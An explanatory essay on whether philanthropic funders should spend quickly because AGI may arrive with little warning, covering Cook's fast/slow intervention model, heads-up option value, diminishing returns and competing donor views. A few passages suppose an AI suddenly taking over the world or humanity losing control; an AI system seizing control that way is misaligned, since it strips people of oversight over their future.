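# Should altruistic funders spend everything quickly because AGI may arrive with little warning?

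## The question and two ways of reading it

Philanthropic funders have to choose when to spend as well as what to spend on. Spending now helps people sooner, but investing the money first can pay for more help later. The possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has renewed debate about this choice. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though forecasters' definitions vary, which leads them to predict different dates. Some writers think the approach of AGI is a reason to give away most philanthropic money within a few years. Others, who take AGI just as seriously, think it is a reason to hold on to the money.

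The sums are large. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the valuations of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. By comparison, the Gates Foundation plans to spend $200 billion and close by 2045 (McKey 2025, *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*). That twenty-year schedule is quick for a foundation but slow for a donor who expects AGI in five years.

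### One foundation, two plans

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, and its trustees think there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives within the next year. They also think they may learn beforehand that it is coming, perhaps because a laboratory announces a result that leaves little doubt. A *heads-up* is information that AGI will arrive within a known, short time. The *window* is the time between the heads-up and AGI's arrival, which might last most of a year or only a few weeks.

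With *front-loading*, the trustees could give away all or most of the $1 billion now, before any heads-up, because a 10% chance is already high enough to worry them. With *contingent spend-down*, they could keep the money invested, continue their usual grants, and spend everything once a heads-up comes. The two plans are easy to confuse because both fit the slogan "spend it all because of AGI", but they require opposite actions now.

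An example shows the difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives this year and, if it is coming, an even chance that the trustees hear of it in time. Leaving false alarms aside, there is then a 5% chance of AGI with warning, a 5% chance of AGI without warning, and a 90% chance of no AGI. A foundation that front-loads has spent its money in all three cases, including the 90% case in which it will want money next year. A foundation that waits for a warning still has its money in that case, but it runs a 5% risk that AGI arrives while the $1 billion is unspent.

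If a warning is certain to come, the foundation that waits runs no risk of holding unspent money when AGI arrives, so it has little reason to hurry today. If no warning can come, that risk goes back up to 10%. A possible warning is therefore a reason to prepare to spend everything quickly when it comes, but it weakens the case for spending everything now. Anyone who cites the chance of a warning in favour of "spending quickly" has to say which of these two plans they mean.

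This calculation counts only whether the money goes out in time, not how well the trustees would spend it. Their spending has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further dollar spent in a given period does less good than the one before. The early grants go to good projects with staff in place, and the later ones go to whatever is left, so spending a billion dollars in six weeks would fund many weaker projects. In 2022, Tristan Cook urged funders of global health and animal welfare to think about preparing for advance warning. Three years later he wrote that "dumping" money at the last minute is a bit silly, but that spending at a higher rate and saving less did not seem so crazy. He was commenting on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), a discussion opened by a biologist under the pen name ScienceMon.

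A funder's *spending rate* is the share of its remaining capital that it spends in a year. Front-loading means a rate near 100% this year. Contingent spend-down means an ordinary rate that rises to 100% when there is warning that AGI is near. Some researchers have built models that give results between the two.

### Giving now or giving later, without AGI

Deciding when to give was hard even before funders had to consider AGI. In *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill surveys the considerations and begins by pointing out that people are inconsistent about delayed giving. They find it odd for an individual to invest money for charity and give it away decades later, yet they think it normal for Harvard to keep its endowment, or for a foundation to spend close to the American legal minimum of 5% a year.

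Investment growth is the most familiar reason to wait. American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century, though MacAskill thinks investors should expect less from now on. A donation invested for thirty years would grow to about 7.5 times its original value at 7%, or 4.3 times at 5%. A common reply is that a gift earns a return too, since a poor family that receives cash may buy a roof or start a business, and estimates of the yearly return on such things are well above the stock market's. MacAskill rejects the comparison because the donor can reinvest the gains on shares in whatever pays best, while the benefits of a gift pass to other people and spread out until they grow no faster than the world economy, at a little over 2% a year.

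Learning where to give may matter more than investment growth. By the figures MacAskill cites, saving a life with bednets against malaria costs about $3,500, while the American government pays about $7 million to save one at home. A donor who switches from American safety programmes to bednets therefore does about 2,000 times as much good per dollar, a larger gain than any index fund offers. MacAskill claims only that further discoveries on this scale are plausible, since people have seriously studied how to do the most good for just a couple of decades.

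Waiting also has *option value*, the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report*, last updated in 2020, says that investing keeps every option open except giving now, which would rule out all the others.

On the other hand, good giving opportunities disappear. As the world gets richer, the most desperate needs become rarer, and other donors fund the cheapest remedies first. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate, and MacAskill estimates that the campaign saved lives for about $27 each. Polio and measles have proved harder and more expensive. Delay also harms the people who need help in the meantime, and Wise (2013) notes in *Giving now vs. later* that ending smallpox in 1967 instead of 1977 would have spared many people.

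War or financial collapse could also wipe out the money, a donor may grow less generous with age, and trustees may come to care about other things. MacAskill thinks legal arrangements partly address these risks. A donor-advised fund, for example, can pay out only to charities, so the donor cannot take the money back for personal use, but could still choose worse charities. MacAskill would trust a later change of mind if it came from reflection and argument, and distrust it if it coincided with a higher income.

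Founders Pledge tried to combine these reasons in one calculation. It multiplied the growth of the money over ten years by the chance that the money survives and keeps its purpose, and then by the change in how much good a dollar can do. For a donor concerned with the long-term future, investing for ten years was on average nine times as good as giving at once. But the plausible range ran from a tenth as good to nearly forty times as good, and investing did better in only 70% of cases. For donors who want to help people alive today, the average was 2.1 times as good, with an even chance that investing does better. For farmed animals it was 4.2 times, with a 60% chance. A few very good outcomes, most of them due to learning, produce the high averages. The calculation multiplies survey answers and extrapolations together, and Founders Pledge advises treating the results with caution.

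### What AGI adds

That sum doesn't include a date on which the value of money changes. The arrival of AGI may be such a date, and a simple example shows how much that can matter.

MacAskill describes a strategy of "watch then pounce". In his example, a donor can do one unit of good today. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new opportunity to do two units appears, and each year that it doesn't, the best remaining option gets 20% worse. The chance that the new opportunity has appeared after seven years is 52%, so waiting for it is worth 0.52 × 2, or 1.04 units, which is more than the one unit from giving today. The value approaches 2 as the donor waits longer.

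If this example also includes a 10% chance each year that AGI arrives and makes the money useless, the donor can take the opportunity only if it comes before AGI does. Both have the same yearly odds, so the chance of that is about 0.5. Waiting is then worth about 0.5 × 2, or 1, however patient the donor is, and the whole advantage of patience is gone. A warning would restore some of it, since a donor who hears in time can still spend the money on something.

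That reasoning all assumes that money is useless after AGI, which is the point people disagree on most. ScienceMon argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) goes horribly, the donor will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help much. Cook agreed that money will probably be useless, because he thinks the most likely outcome is that humanity dies out or loses control of its future.

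Caleb Maresca replied in the same discussion that the outcomes could be less extreme. AI might displace most human labour and leave billions of people without work or savings while the returns to capital rise. Money saved beforehand would then have grown, and people would still badly need it. Animals might also need help, since a future that is good for humans may not be good for them.

Money might also buy more during an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025, estimates that the world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If current trends continue until AI systems do as much research as people do, AI research effort would keep growing at least twenty-five-fold a year, enough to fit a century of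 technical progress into a decade. A funder with capital at that point could buy *AI labour*, meaning research or other work done by AI systems, by paying for computing time. The capital might also have grown by then. In a July 2026 podcast, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson suggested that investors who take AI seriously could plausibly see their money grow ten- to a hundredfold, according to the summary in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* Seven years earlier, MacAskill had guessed that investment growth might be the least important part of the question.

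Dividing time into "before AGI" and "after AGI" may be too coarse. Jackson Wagner, another participant in ScienceMon's discussion, thinks there will probably be a transition in which AI of roughly human ability is changing the economy while ordinary people can still influence what happens. Donors in that period would have more money and a clearer idea of what matters, but many other donors would be paying attention by then too. Wagner argues against saving everything until after the transition, when the future may already be out of people's control. He leaves open whether to spend during the transition or today, when fewer donors are paying attention but it is harder to tell what matters.

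### Whose money it is

The answer also depends on what the money is for. Funders of global health and animal welfare are mostly not trying to affect AI. AGI matters to them because it may cut short the benefits they are paying for. A year of schooling, for example, benefits someone over a working life that AGI may transform, whereas a painkiller helps within the week. Many people in the field do not think about AGI in these terms. In the 2022 discussion *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, someone working for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, wrote that the date of AGI makes no difference to the daily work, but that vaccines, gene drives and new insecticides might.

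Funders of AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, are in a different position because they want to influence AGI itself, and some of their work has to happen before it arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues, for example, that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion begins. For these funders, a late grant can be worthless even if other good causes remain. But AI labour might soon do some of the research they fund better and more cheaply, which gives them a reason to wait that a bednet charity mostly lacks.

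Budget size matters within both groups. A donor with $10,000 can give it all to the best project available without noticing diminishing returns, but a foundation with $10 billion has to hold some of its money back or fund weaker projects. That may be why MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and why Founders Pledge warns that its advice for individuals becomes less reliable for budgets above $100 million. The small donors in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, a couple who had been giving away half since 2014, drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025 because they believe this is a critical window for keeping very powerful AI from turning out disastrously.

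### Three answers

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argues that large donors should spend 30–50% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while their dollars are still a large part of all giving and people still have some control over events. MacAskill and Davidson would hold most of the money and spend it during the intelligence explosion itself, with perhaps 5% spent by the end of 2029 in MacAskill's draft estimate. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, support a higher but steady rate. They tentatively concluded that AI safety funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital every year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual figure was at most 3%.

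## The original proposal: short-lived benefits before AGI

In July 2022, Tristan Cook proposed in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* that funders prepare for advance warning of AGI. By "neartermists" he meant people who work on or donate to global health or animal welfare. The post grew out of his larger project with Guillaume Corlouer on AI safety spending.

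### Fast and slow interventions

Cook divides a neartermist funder's options into two types. A *fast intervention* does almost all its good in the year the funder pays for it. His examples are pain relief medicines and paying people to eat fewer animal products, which they do while the payments last. A *slow intervention* does some good in the first year and continues to do good for many years. Examples include schooling that raises a person's earnings and a law that improves the treatment of farm animals.

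Cook thinks most of the best options in global health and animal welfare are slow. But their advantage comes from benefits that add up over decades, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if they also did the most good within a single year. So some fast interventions that look mediocre over the long run would probably do more good than them in one year.

He then assumes that slow interventions yield nothing more once AGI arrives, because by then everyone may be either dead or living in a world of plenty. If a funder knew that AGI was one year away, only the first year's benefits would count, and all the money should go to fast interventions. Funders may never be that certain, but one who sees a 50% chance of AGI next year should still spend somewhat more on fast interventions than one who sees a 10% chance. The possibility of AGI works like a discount rate, making benefits worth less the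 later they come.

Cook "weakly" endorses three recommendations. Funders should allow for the chance of AGI when they estimate how much good a slow intervention does. They should spend a little faster than they would if they ignored AGI. They should also consider paying for fast interventions, and perhaps build the organisations needed to spend on them in bulk if a heads-up comes. Cook would have a funder spend everything only after a heads-up, so he is not recommending front-loading.

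Real programmes are harder to sort than his examples. Paying people to eat less meat helps animals only once farms respond by raising fewer of them. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* puts that delay at 18–22 months for cattle and probably less for chickens. With a one-year window, spending to reduce beef consumption might come too late, but spending to reduce chicken consumption could still do some good. Many campaigns that press companies to treat animals better take three to five years to make a difference, according to *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*. They could help if AGI is a decade away but would be useless with only a year's warning.

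### The model

Cook also built a small mathematical model that finds the best amount to spend on each type of intervention in each year. In slightly simplified notation, the funder has capital M, which earns interest at a rate r and shrinks with spending on fast interventions (f) and slow ones (s):

dM/dt = rM − f − s

Spending on slow interventions builds up a stock of continuing benefits, B. This might be all the past schooling that people still profit from. The stock wears off at a rate λ:

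dB/dt = c·s^a − λB

The constant c sets how much good slow spending does, and the exponent a sets how quickly its returns diminish. If a is 0.5, a funder who spends four times as much in a year does only twice as much good.

The funder then chooses f and s over time to make the total good, U, as large as possible:

U = ∫ e^(−kt) × { [(g·f)^b + B] × P(no AGI by t) + h × M^b × P(AGI arrives at t) } dt

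The part in square brackets is the good done at time t: the immediate benefit of fast spending, where g and b play the same roles as c and a, plus the benefit still flowing from the slow stock. This good counts only if AGI has not yet arrived. The second part covers the case, with probability h, in which the funder learns of AGI one year ahead and spends all remaining capital on fast interventions. The factor e^(−kt) discounts everything for reasons other than AGI, such as other catastrophes or a shortage of good opportunities in later years.

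In this model, neither money nor the slow stock has any value after AGI, so any capital the funder still holds when AGI arrives without warning is wasted. The heads-up term is a reason to keep some capital anyway, but diminishing returns limit how much good a final year of spending can do. If b is 0.5, spending twenty times the usual fast budget in that year does only about 4.5 times the usual good.

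Cook ran the model with two sets of forecasts. In the first, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The best fast intervention does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run, before accounting for AGI or discounting. Cook also assumes that capital grows at 5% a year, the discount rate for reasons other than AGI is 3%, returns diminish equally for both types of intervention, and there is a 50% chance of one year's warning. The best plan includes some spending on fast interventions even before a warning. Cook attributes this partly to AGI and partly to the funder having already bought the best slow opportunities.

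In the second example, he changed only the forecasts, to a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and 75% by 2040. As one would expect, this increased the optimal amount of fast spending in the model.

Cook warned that the model was "not very robust", that it was sensitive to its inputs, and that he had made it for illustration rather than for decisions. It fixes the advance notice of AGI at exactly one year and assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same over time. To make the calculation finite, he had to compress the AGI forecasts into a limited period, which gives them an artificial jump. He also called his treatment of the discount rate "slapdash". The examples therefore show the direction of AGI's effect on spending, but they are poor evidence for its size.

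### How near AGI has to be

A simpler calculation, not Cook's own, shows the rough size of the effect. Suppose a slow intervention gives 1 unit of benefit a year for 20 years, and a fast one that costs the same gives 5 units at once. As in Cook's examples, the fast intervention gives five times the slow one's first-year benefit and a quarter of its total benefit.

Now suppose that AGI has the same chance, q, of arriving each year, and that it ends the slow benefits. The first unit is safe, the second arrives with probability 1 − q, the third with probability (1 − q)², and so on. The expected total is

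(1 − (1 − q)^20) / q

This equals 5 when q is just under 20%. Below that, a funder who can choose only one of the two should choose the slow intervention. A 20% yearly chance of AGI means roughly even odds that it arrives within three years, so the fast intervention is the better choice only if the funder thinks AGI is very near. If the funder also discounts later benefits by 3% a year, as in Cook's examples, the threshold falls to about 17%.

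Diminishing returns make the change more gradual, because the first dollars spent on fast interventions can do more good than the last dollars spent on slow ones. The table shows how a funder should split a fixed yearly budget if the benefit of each type of intervention grows with the square root of spending. The rows for 18 and 8 years roughly match the forecasts in Cook's two examples, counted from 2022.

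| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI within | Expected benefit of the slow intervention | Share of budget for fast interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 20 | 6% |
| 3.8% | 18 years | 14.2 | 11% |
| 8.3% | 8 years | 9.9 | 20% |
| 20% | 3 years | 4.9 | 51% |
| 50% | 1 year | 2 | 86% |

Even with a 50% chance of AGI within eight years, four-fifths of the money goes to slow interventions. That fits Cook's modest wording. His argument supports a moderate shift toward faster interventions under most forecasts, and a drastic one only when AGI is a few years away or less.

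A moderate shift can still matter a great deal to a particular charity. GiveWell, which researches and recommends global health charities, has used a discount rate of 4% a year, and its deworming estimates are especially sensitive to that figure. Deworming programmes give children pills against parasitic worms, and as *GiveWell misuses discount rates* explains, most of the estimated benefit comes from higher earnings over several decades. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a follow-up to Cook's post, asked what would happen to those estimates if GiveWell took AI forecasts seriously. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.)

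The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 50%, the same as in Cook's first example. That is equivalent to 3.8% a year. With an allowance for other upheavals, this probability would raise GiveWell's discount rate to about 7% and cut the estimated value of deworming by 45–46%. A survey of 738 experts gave a median date of 2059, which would suggest a discount rate of about 5% and a cut of 19%. The estimated value of charities that mainly prevent deaths would fall much less, because GiveWell does not discount the value of the lives they save.

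Some funders may prefer fast interventions even where slow ones have higher expected value. *Transformative AI is not a decisive argument for near term* describes donors who dislike paying for something that will probably make no difference. They may refuse a project with a 5% chance of working as intended, however large the benefit if it does. On short AGI forecasts, many slow interventions are also unlikely to work as intended. But this reason depends on the donor's attitude to risk, so it would not sway a donor who wants to do the most good on average.

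### Do the benefits stop at AGI?

The calculation depends on the assumption that slow benefits end when AGI arrives. Cook's reasons are that people may all be dead by then or may all have plenty. If humanity dies out, the assumption holds for anything meant to help people, but if AGI brings plenty, it holds mainly for income. Someone made rich by AI would gain little from the extra earnings that schooling or deworming brings, whereas preventing a child's death from malaria the year before AGI would let that child share in the plenty.

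A commenter on Cook's post argued that if a superintelligence that serves human interests is coming soon, keeping people alive until it arrives could be worth a great deal. The commenter suggested HIV treatment that might cost too much over a lifetime but be good value for a year, or cheaper bednets that stop working after a year. These were guesses without cost estimates, but they show that a short-lived programme can have benefits that last for decades. Such a programme doesn't obviously fit either of Cook's two types.

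A reply to the follow-up on GiveWell went further and argued that AI might make saving a life more valuable, because the person saved could live longer and better. On this view, funders should discount life-saving work only for the chance of extinction or a global catastrophe. The follow-up's author found the idea interesting and wondered whether life expectancy for people alive today should be more than 100 years.

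The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion about children's health in an October 2024 column in the Taipei Times. He wrote that AI might produce medicines that let people live ten years longer, which would raise the return on preventing harm that is hard to undo, such as brain damage from lead or malnutrition. Problems that people can fix later become less urgent, because AI might halve the cost of fixing them. Cook's argument counts against preventing lead poisoning when AGI is near, because the benefits arrive slowly, but Cowen's counts in favour of it because the damage is hard to reverse. Cowen's case would weaken if AI also led to treatments that repair the brain damage.

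Even a moderate chance that benefits will last is enough to overturn Cook's conclusion. In the illustration above, suppose that AGI is certain to arrive in one year. The slow intervention will have given 1 unit by then, with 19 still to come. If p is the chance that those 19 units survive AGI, the expected total is 1 + 19p. This is more than the fast intervention's 5 units if p is above 4/19, or about 21%. A funder who thinks the chance is higher than that should choose the slow intervention, even knowing that AGI will arrive in a year.

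The benefits might also continue for some time after AGI arrives if it is slow to reach poor people. In *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people*, a forum discussion about global health programmes, one participant argued that funders should ask when AI will improve life for the people a programme serves, which could be long after the technology exists. Another replied that the Industrial Revolution had probably lifted more people out of poverty than any health programme. The first agreed that its effect was large but said that it took a long time. In the illustration, a delay of five years is enough to favour the slow intervention, which then gives at least 6 units however soon AGI comes.

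People disagree about how long the delay would be. The GiveWell follow-up was based on a world that quickly moved to collapse or to economic growth of at least 20% a year, and its writer conceded in discussion that a slower transition weakened the argument. Another participant thought a long delay was likely only if certain scientific problems turn out to be very hard. Cook's assumption is safest for a funder who expects AGI to kill everyone, or to make even the poorest people rich almost at once. For other funders, it is a reason to be wary of programmes that raise incomes over decades, but a weak reason to stop funding programmes that save lives.

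### Why not spend the money on AI?

Jackson Wagner, who later took part in the 2025 discussion of giving and short timelines, raised a more basic objection in a 2022 comment on Cook's post. He supposed that most funders of global health and animal welfare think AGI is unlikely this century, so it hardly affects their calculations. He thought a funder who became convinced that AGI was close should try to prepare for the changes or influence them. Putting everything into quick improvements in welfare instead "almost seems like parody", he wrote. He compared it to *Ultra-near-termism*, an April Fools' post that recommends discount rates so high that only the very near future matters.

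He allowed two exceptions, though he found both shaky. A funder might support global health to build the reputation and capacity of the effective altruism movement, which could later help with AI safety. Or a funder might think AGI is a huge problem that nobody can do anything about.

Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, doubted that these funders had considered AGI and had judged it unlikely. He guessed that many of them instead think about AGI and global health separately, or doubt that they could do anything useful about AI, and he suggested a survey to find out. Cook agreed. In a discussion the following month, Cook said that people working on other causes seemed mostly to ignore when AGI might arrive, though he had not looked into it closely. One participant defended this approach, arguing that charities outside AI serve as a hedge in case AGI never comes and so should plan for an ordinary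 future.

Cook agreed that Wagner had a fair point about parody. But he considered global health and animal welfare worthwhile in themselves, and he predicted that spending everything after a heads-up would seem more acceptable as AGI approached. Donors had earmarked so much money for these causes that he thought even a small chance of being able to use a heads-up justified some planning.

The word "earmarked" partly answers Wagner's objection. If a foundation's money can go only to global health, its trustees cannot choose AI safety, but they still have to decide what to fund in the last year before AGI. The objection is stronger for a funder who is free to choose. Cook's model compares fast interventions only with slow ones in the same causes, so it cannot show whether relieving pain for a year is better than trying to make the transition go well. That depends on whether more money could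 improve the transition at such short notice.

Some donors doubt that they could help with AI at all. ScienceMon, who works on cures for lung disease, wrote in 2025 that he had neither the technical skills nor the policy conviction to do anything about AI safety, and that he felt personally scolded by Wagner's old comment. Wagner apologised, explaining that he had thought Cook was advising huge donors such as Open Philanthropy and that he admired anyone who gave to effective health charities. He also accepted that near-term welfare was one of three reasonable options for someone at least 99% sure that AI will cause human extinction, along with technical safety research and efforts to halt AI development worldwide.

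For everyone else, Wagner looked for projects between proven health charities and AI safety research. Donors could push for faster clinical trials, so that medicines discovered with AI reach patients sooner, or for early access to those medicines in poor countries. They could also help those countries' governments use AI to speed up economic growth. He thought such work might do good now and shape the long-term future, though he was unsure how much of it would be as effective as the best charities.

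By then Cook himself had settled on the milder of his original proposals, a higher spending rate.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since moved closer to both men's views. In June 2026 it invited proposals on global health in a world that AI transforms, with most grants worth up to $10 million. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa 2026) gives examples similar to Wagner's, such as planning for an institution that would make sure AI's benefits reach the world's poor.

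A month later, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it did so mainly because it expected much more money for global health in future, both from its largest donors and from others, and secondarily because of the advance of AI. If AI makes the world far richer, poor countries may need less aid later, so a shorter timeline favours spending a fixed sum sooner. This is the faster spending that Cook recommended, but the money isn't going to short-lived relief. One grant pays to give infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic that reduced child deaths by about 14% in a large trial. Most of the benefit will come in the decades those children go on to live, which may well be after AGI.

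## What a possible heads-up does to the value of waiting

Cook thinks funders of global health and animal welfare should spend everything once a heads-up comes. Until then, they and AI safety funders still have to decide what to do with their money. The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI safety funders should mostly wait. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he argues that people have usually learned to control a technology by seeing how it does concrete tasks, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. He makes an exception if AI advances in unusually large jumps.

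A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* argued that if a single AI might suddenly take over the world, there would be few signs beforehand, so people would have to work on the problem far in advance. But even if things change fast, waiting makes sense as long as there is enough warning and resources can move to the problem in time. A small model shows how likely the warning has to be for waiting to make sense.

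### A model with two periods

The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. A funder can spend a dollar now or hold it for a year. A dollar spent now does 1 unit of good. The good that a held dollar does depends on what happens during the year:

- AGI comes after a usable heads-up, meaning one early enough for the funder to act on. The funder spends the dollar in the window, where it does k units of good.
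- AGI comes without a usable heads-up. The funder still has the dollar afterwards, when it does v units of good.
- AGI does not come. The dollar has earned a return, and it does G units of good next year.

If p is the chance that AGI comes this year, and h is the chance of a usable heads-up if it does, a held dollar is worth on average

p·h·k + p·(1 − h)·v + (1 − p)·G

Suppose p is 10%, a dollar does as much good in the window as it does today (k = 1), and money is worthless after AGI (v = 0). Capital grows by 5% and opportunities stay the same, so G is 1.05. If no warning is possible (h = 0), a held dollar is worth 0.945, and the funder should spend it now. If the chance of a warning is 50%, the held dollar is worth 0.995, which is almost as good as spending. If a warning is certain, it is worth 1.045, and the funder should wait. Holding is better than spending when h is above 55%.

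A funder who holds a dollar loses one unit of good if AGI arrives without warning and gains 0.05 units if AGI does not arrive. The chance that it does not arrive is 90%, so the expected gain is 0.045 units. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving without warning is below 4.5%, which means that more than 55% of the 10% risk must come with a warning. *We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar point about AI safety, arguing that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. At 5% growth, giving too late loses twenty times as much good as giving too early, but at 50% growth it loses only twice as much.

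| Chance of AGI this year | Worth next year if no AGI (G) | Held dollar, no warning possible | Held dollar, even chance of warning | Held dollar, certain warning | Holding is better if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.945 | 0.995 | 1.045 | 55% |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.525 | 0.775 | 1.025 | 95% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.45 | any value |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 50% |

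In every row, holding the money becomes more attractive as a heads-up becomes more likely. The reason to spend early is the chance that AGI arrives without a heads-up, p·(1 − h). A funder who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this year should therefore still hold the money if a usable heads-up is almost certain, while one who puts the chance at 10% but expects no heads-up should spend everything, unless the money would be worth much more next year.

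When v is zero, the chance of a warning (h) and the value of a dollar in the window relative to today (k) affect the model's result only through their product. A certain warning after which a dollar does half as much good as it does today is therefore worth the same as a 50% chance of a warning after which it does just as much. With a 10% chance of AGI and 5% growth, the product has to exceed 0.55 for waiting to be better than spending now. If k is 0.5, even a certain warning wouldn't justify waiting.

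If money keeps some of its value after AGI, the funder needs a warning less. With the same chance of AGI and the same growth, holding is as good as spending even without a warning when v reaches 0.55. Participants in ScienceMon's discussion disagreed about whether v is near zero or well above one.

G depends on much more than investment growth. MacAskill and Davidson expect capital to grow at least tenfold over the coming years, while Carol N expects so much new giving that money could grow tenfold and still do less good than it would today. A funder may also learn more while waiting.

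A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, which urges shareholders in AI companies to donate early, gave an example with invented numbers. A donor values $1 for a favourite project now as much as $1.70 for that project in a year, but would accept $1.40 in a year if the money could go to any project, because a better one may turn up. The chance to change projects therefore lowers the return needed to justify waiting from 70% to 40%. But a donor with these preferences who earned only 5% would have a G of 0.75. At a 10% chance of AGI, a held dollar would be worth less than 0.78 even if a warning were certain, so the donor should give now.

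### What the warning itself is worth

A funder who has already spent everything can do nothing with a heads-up. One who still has money can move it into the window, where each dollar does k units of good instead of v. The possibility of a warning therefore adds this much to the value of a held dollar:

p·h·(k − v)

This is the option value of a warning. With a 10% chance of AGI, a 50% chance of warning, k = 1 and v = 0, it is 0.05, as much as a year's investment growth. The option is worth nothing if money would do more good after AGI than in the window, because the funder should then ignore the warning and keep holding the money.

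Cook and Corlouer found a much larger benefit for AI safety funders. They call the heads-up a "fire alarm", and their model measures success by the probability that AGI goes well. A six-month alarm during which funders spend 10% of their money improved the result by 36% compared with no alarm. A one-year alarm during which they spend 20% improved it by 56%. The sizes of these gains are doubtful, though, because Cook later acknowledged that the value the model assigns to spending after the alarm wrongly depends on the unit of money used.

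Better forecasts can also be valuable years before a heads-up. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, considered a funder who is nearly certain that AGI is some way off and then learns that it is near. In his model, switching to the best plan for the new date does 40% more good than keeping the old one. A funder who makes the opposite switch does 20% more good. These figures rest on Cook's best guesses for the other inputs. They suggest that wrongly expecting AGI to be far off is worse than wrongly expecting it soon, but a funder can benefit from switching plans only while some of the money is left.

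### Why diminishing returns rule out "all"

So far we have assumed that every dollar spent in a given year does the same amount of good, which made the best plan either to spend everything or to hold everything. But large foundations face diminishing returns, so suppose instead that the good done in each period grows with the square root of spending. Keep k = 1 and 5% growth, and assume money is worthless after AGI.

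A held sum is then worth W times as much as the same sum spent now, where

W = p·h + (1 − p)·√1.05

The funder does the most good by making the last dollar spent now do as much as the last dollar held. That happens when the share spent now is

1 / (1 + W²)

At a 10% chance of AGI, the share to spend now is 54% if no warning is possible and 49% if a warning is certain. The difference is small because the 90% chance that AGI does not come already gives the funder good reason to keep nearly half the money. At a 50% chance of AGI, a certain warning lowers the share much more, from 79% to 49%.

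In the model, spending everything is best only if W is zero, which requires that AGI is certain to come this year, that no usable heads-up can come, and that money is worthless afterwards. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and there is a 50% chance of AGI this year, with no possible warning. If the foundation holds back $10 million, it gives up the weakest 1% of this year's grants, which reduces the good it does now by about 0.5%. Half the time, it loses the $10 million to AGI. The other half, it can spend the money on the best of next year's grants, which on average do about ten times as much good as the grants it gave up.

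This result assumes that other donors wouldn't fund next year's best grants. If they would, the foundation's $10 million would go to weaker ones. Suppose others spend $1 billion on the same cause this year, the chance of AGI is 10%, and no warning is possible. If the others will spend about $1.8 billion or more next year, the foundation should spend its whole billion now. If a warning is guaranteed, that figure rises to about $2.2 billion, assuming the others spend as much in the window as they would in an ordinary year. So it can be right for one funder to spend everything even when it would be wrong for all funders together to do so.

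The model also has only two periods, which makes it understate the value of waiting. It forces the funder to spend whatever is left next year, although a real funder could go on holding some of it. If the same choice comes round every year with the same odds, and no warning is possible, the best share of remaining capital to spend each year is

1 − (1 − p)² × 1.05

The table compares the two versions for a funder that has the field to itself.

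| Chance of AGI each year | Warning | Share to spend now, two periods | Share to spend each year, choice repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | impossible | 54% | 15% |
| 10% | certain | 49% | 9% |
| 50% | impossible | 79% | 74% |
| 50% | certain | 49% | 35% |

At a 10% yearly chance of AGI, most of the urgency in the two-period result came from forcing the funder to spend in year two. At 50%, the funder has good reason to expect few later years, so the number of periods matters less unless a warning is likely. Michael Dickens, a writer on philanthropy, used a different model with many periods in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021) and found low spending rates. With even odds of AGI within ten years, the recommended rate was 5% a year for the first decade. Dickens called it a toy model and noted that more money cannot instantly produce more research.

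If returns do not diminish, waiting is also more valuable over several years than over one. In the original example, a warning must still be at least 55% likely to justify waiting. But if a warning is certain, a dollar held until it comes is worth 1.82 on average, compared with 1.045 over a single year.

### Planning for AGI without a warning

In the model, a dollar spent now has the same value whether or not AGI follows within the year. But a dollar spent on AI safety may do more good if AGI comes without warning, because people will have had little time to do anything else about it. Another commenter on Wei Dai's post supposed that sudden and gradual AI takeoffs are equally likely, and that a gradual one would provide enough evidence to attract ten times as much funding. On those assumptions, people working today should prepare for a sudden takeoff, because more reluctant donors will pay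 for work on a gradual one.

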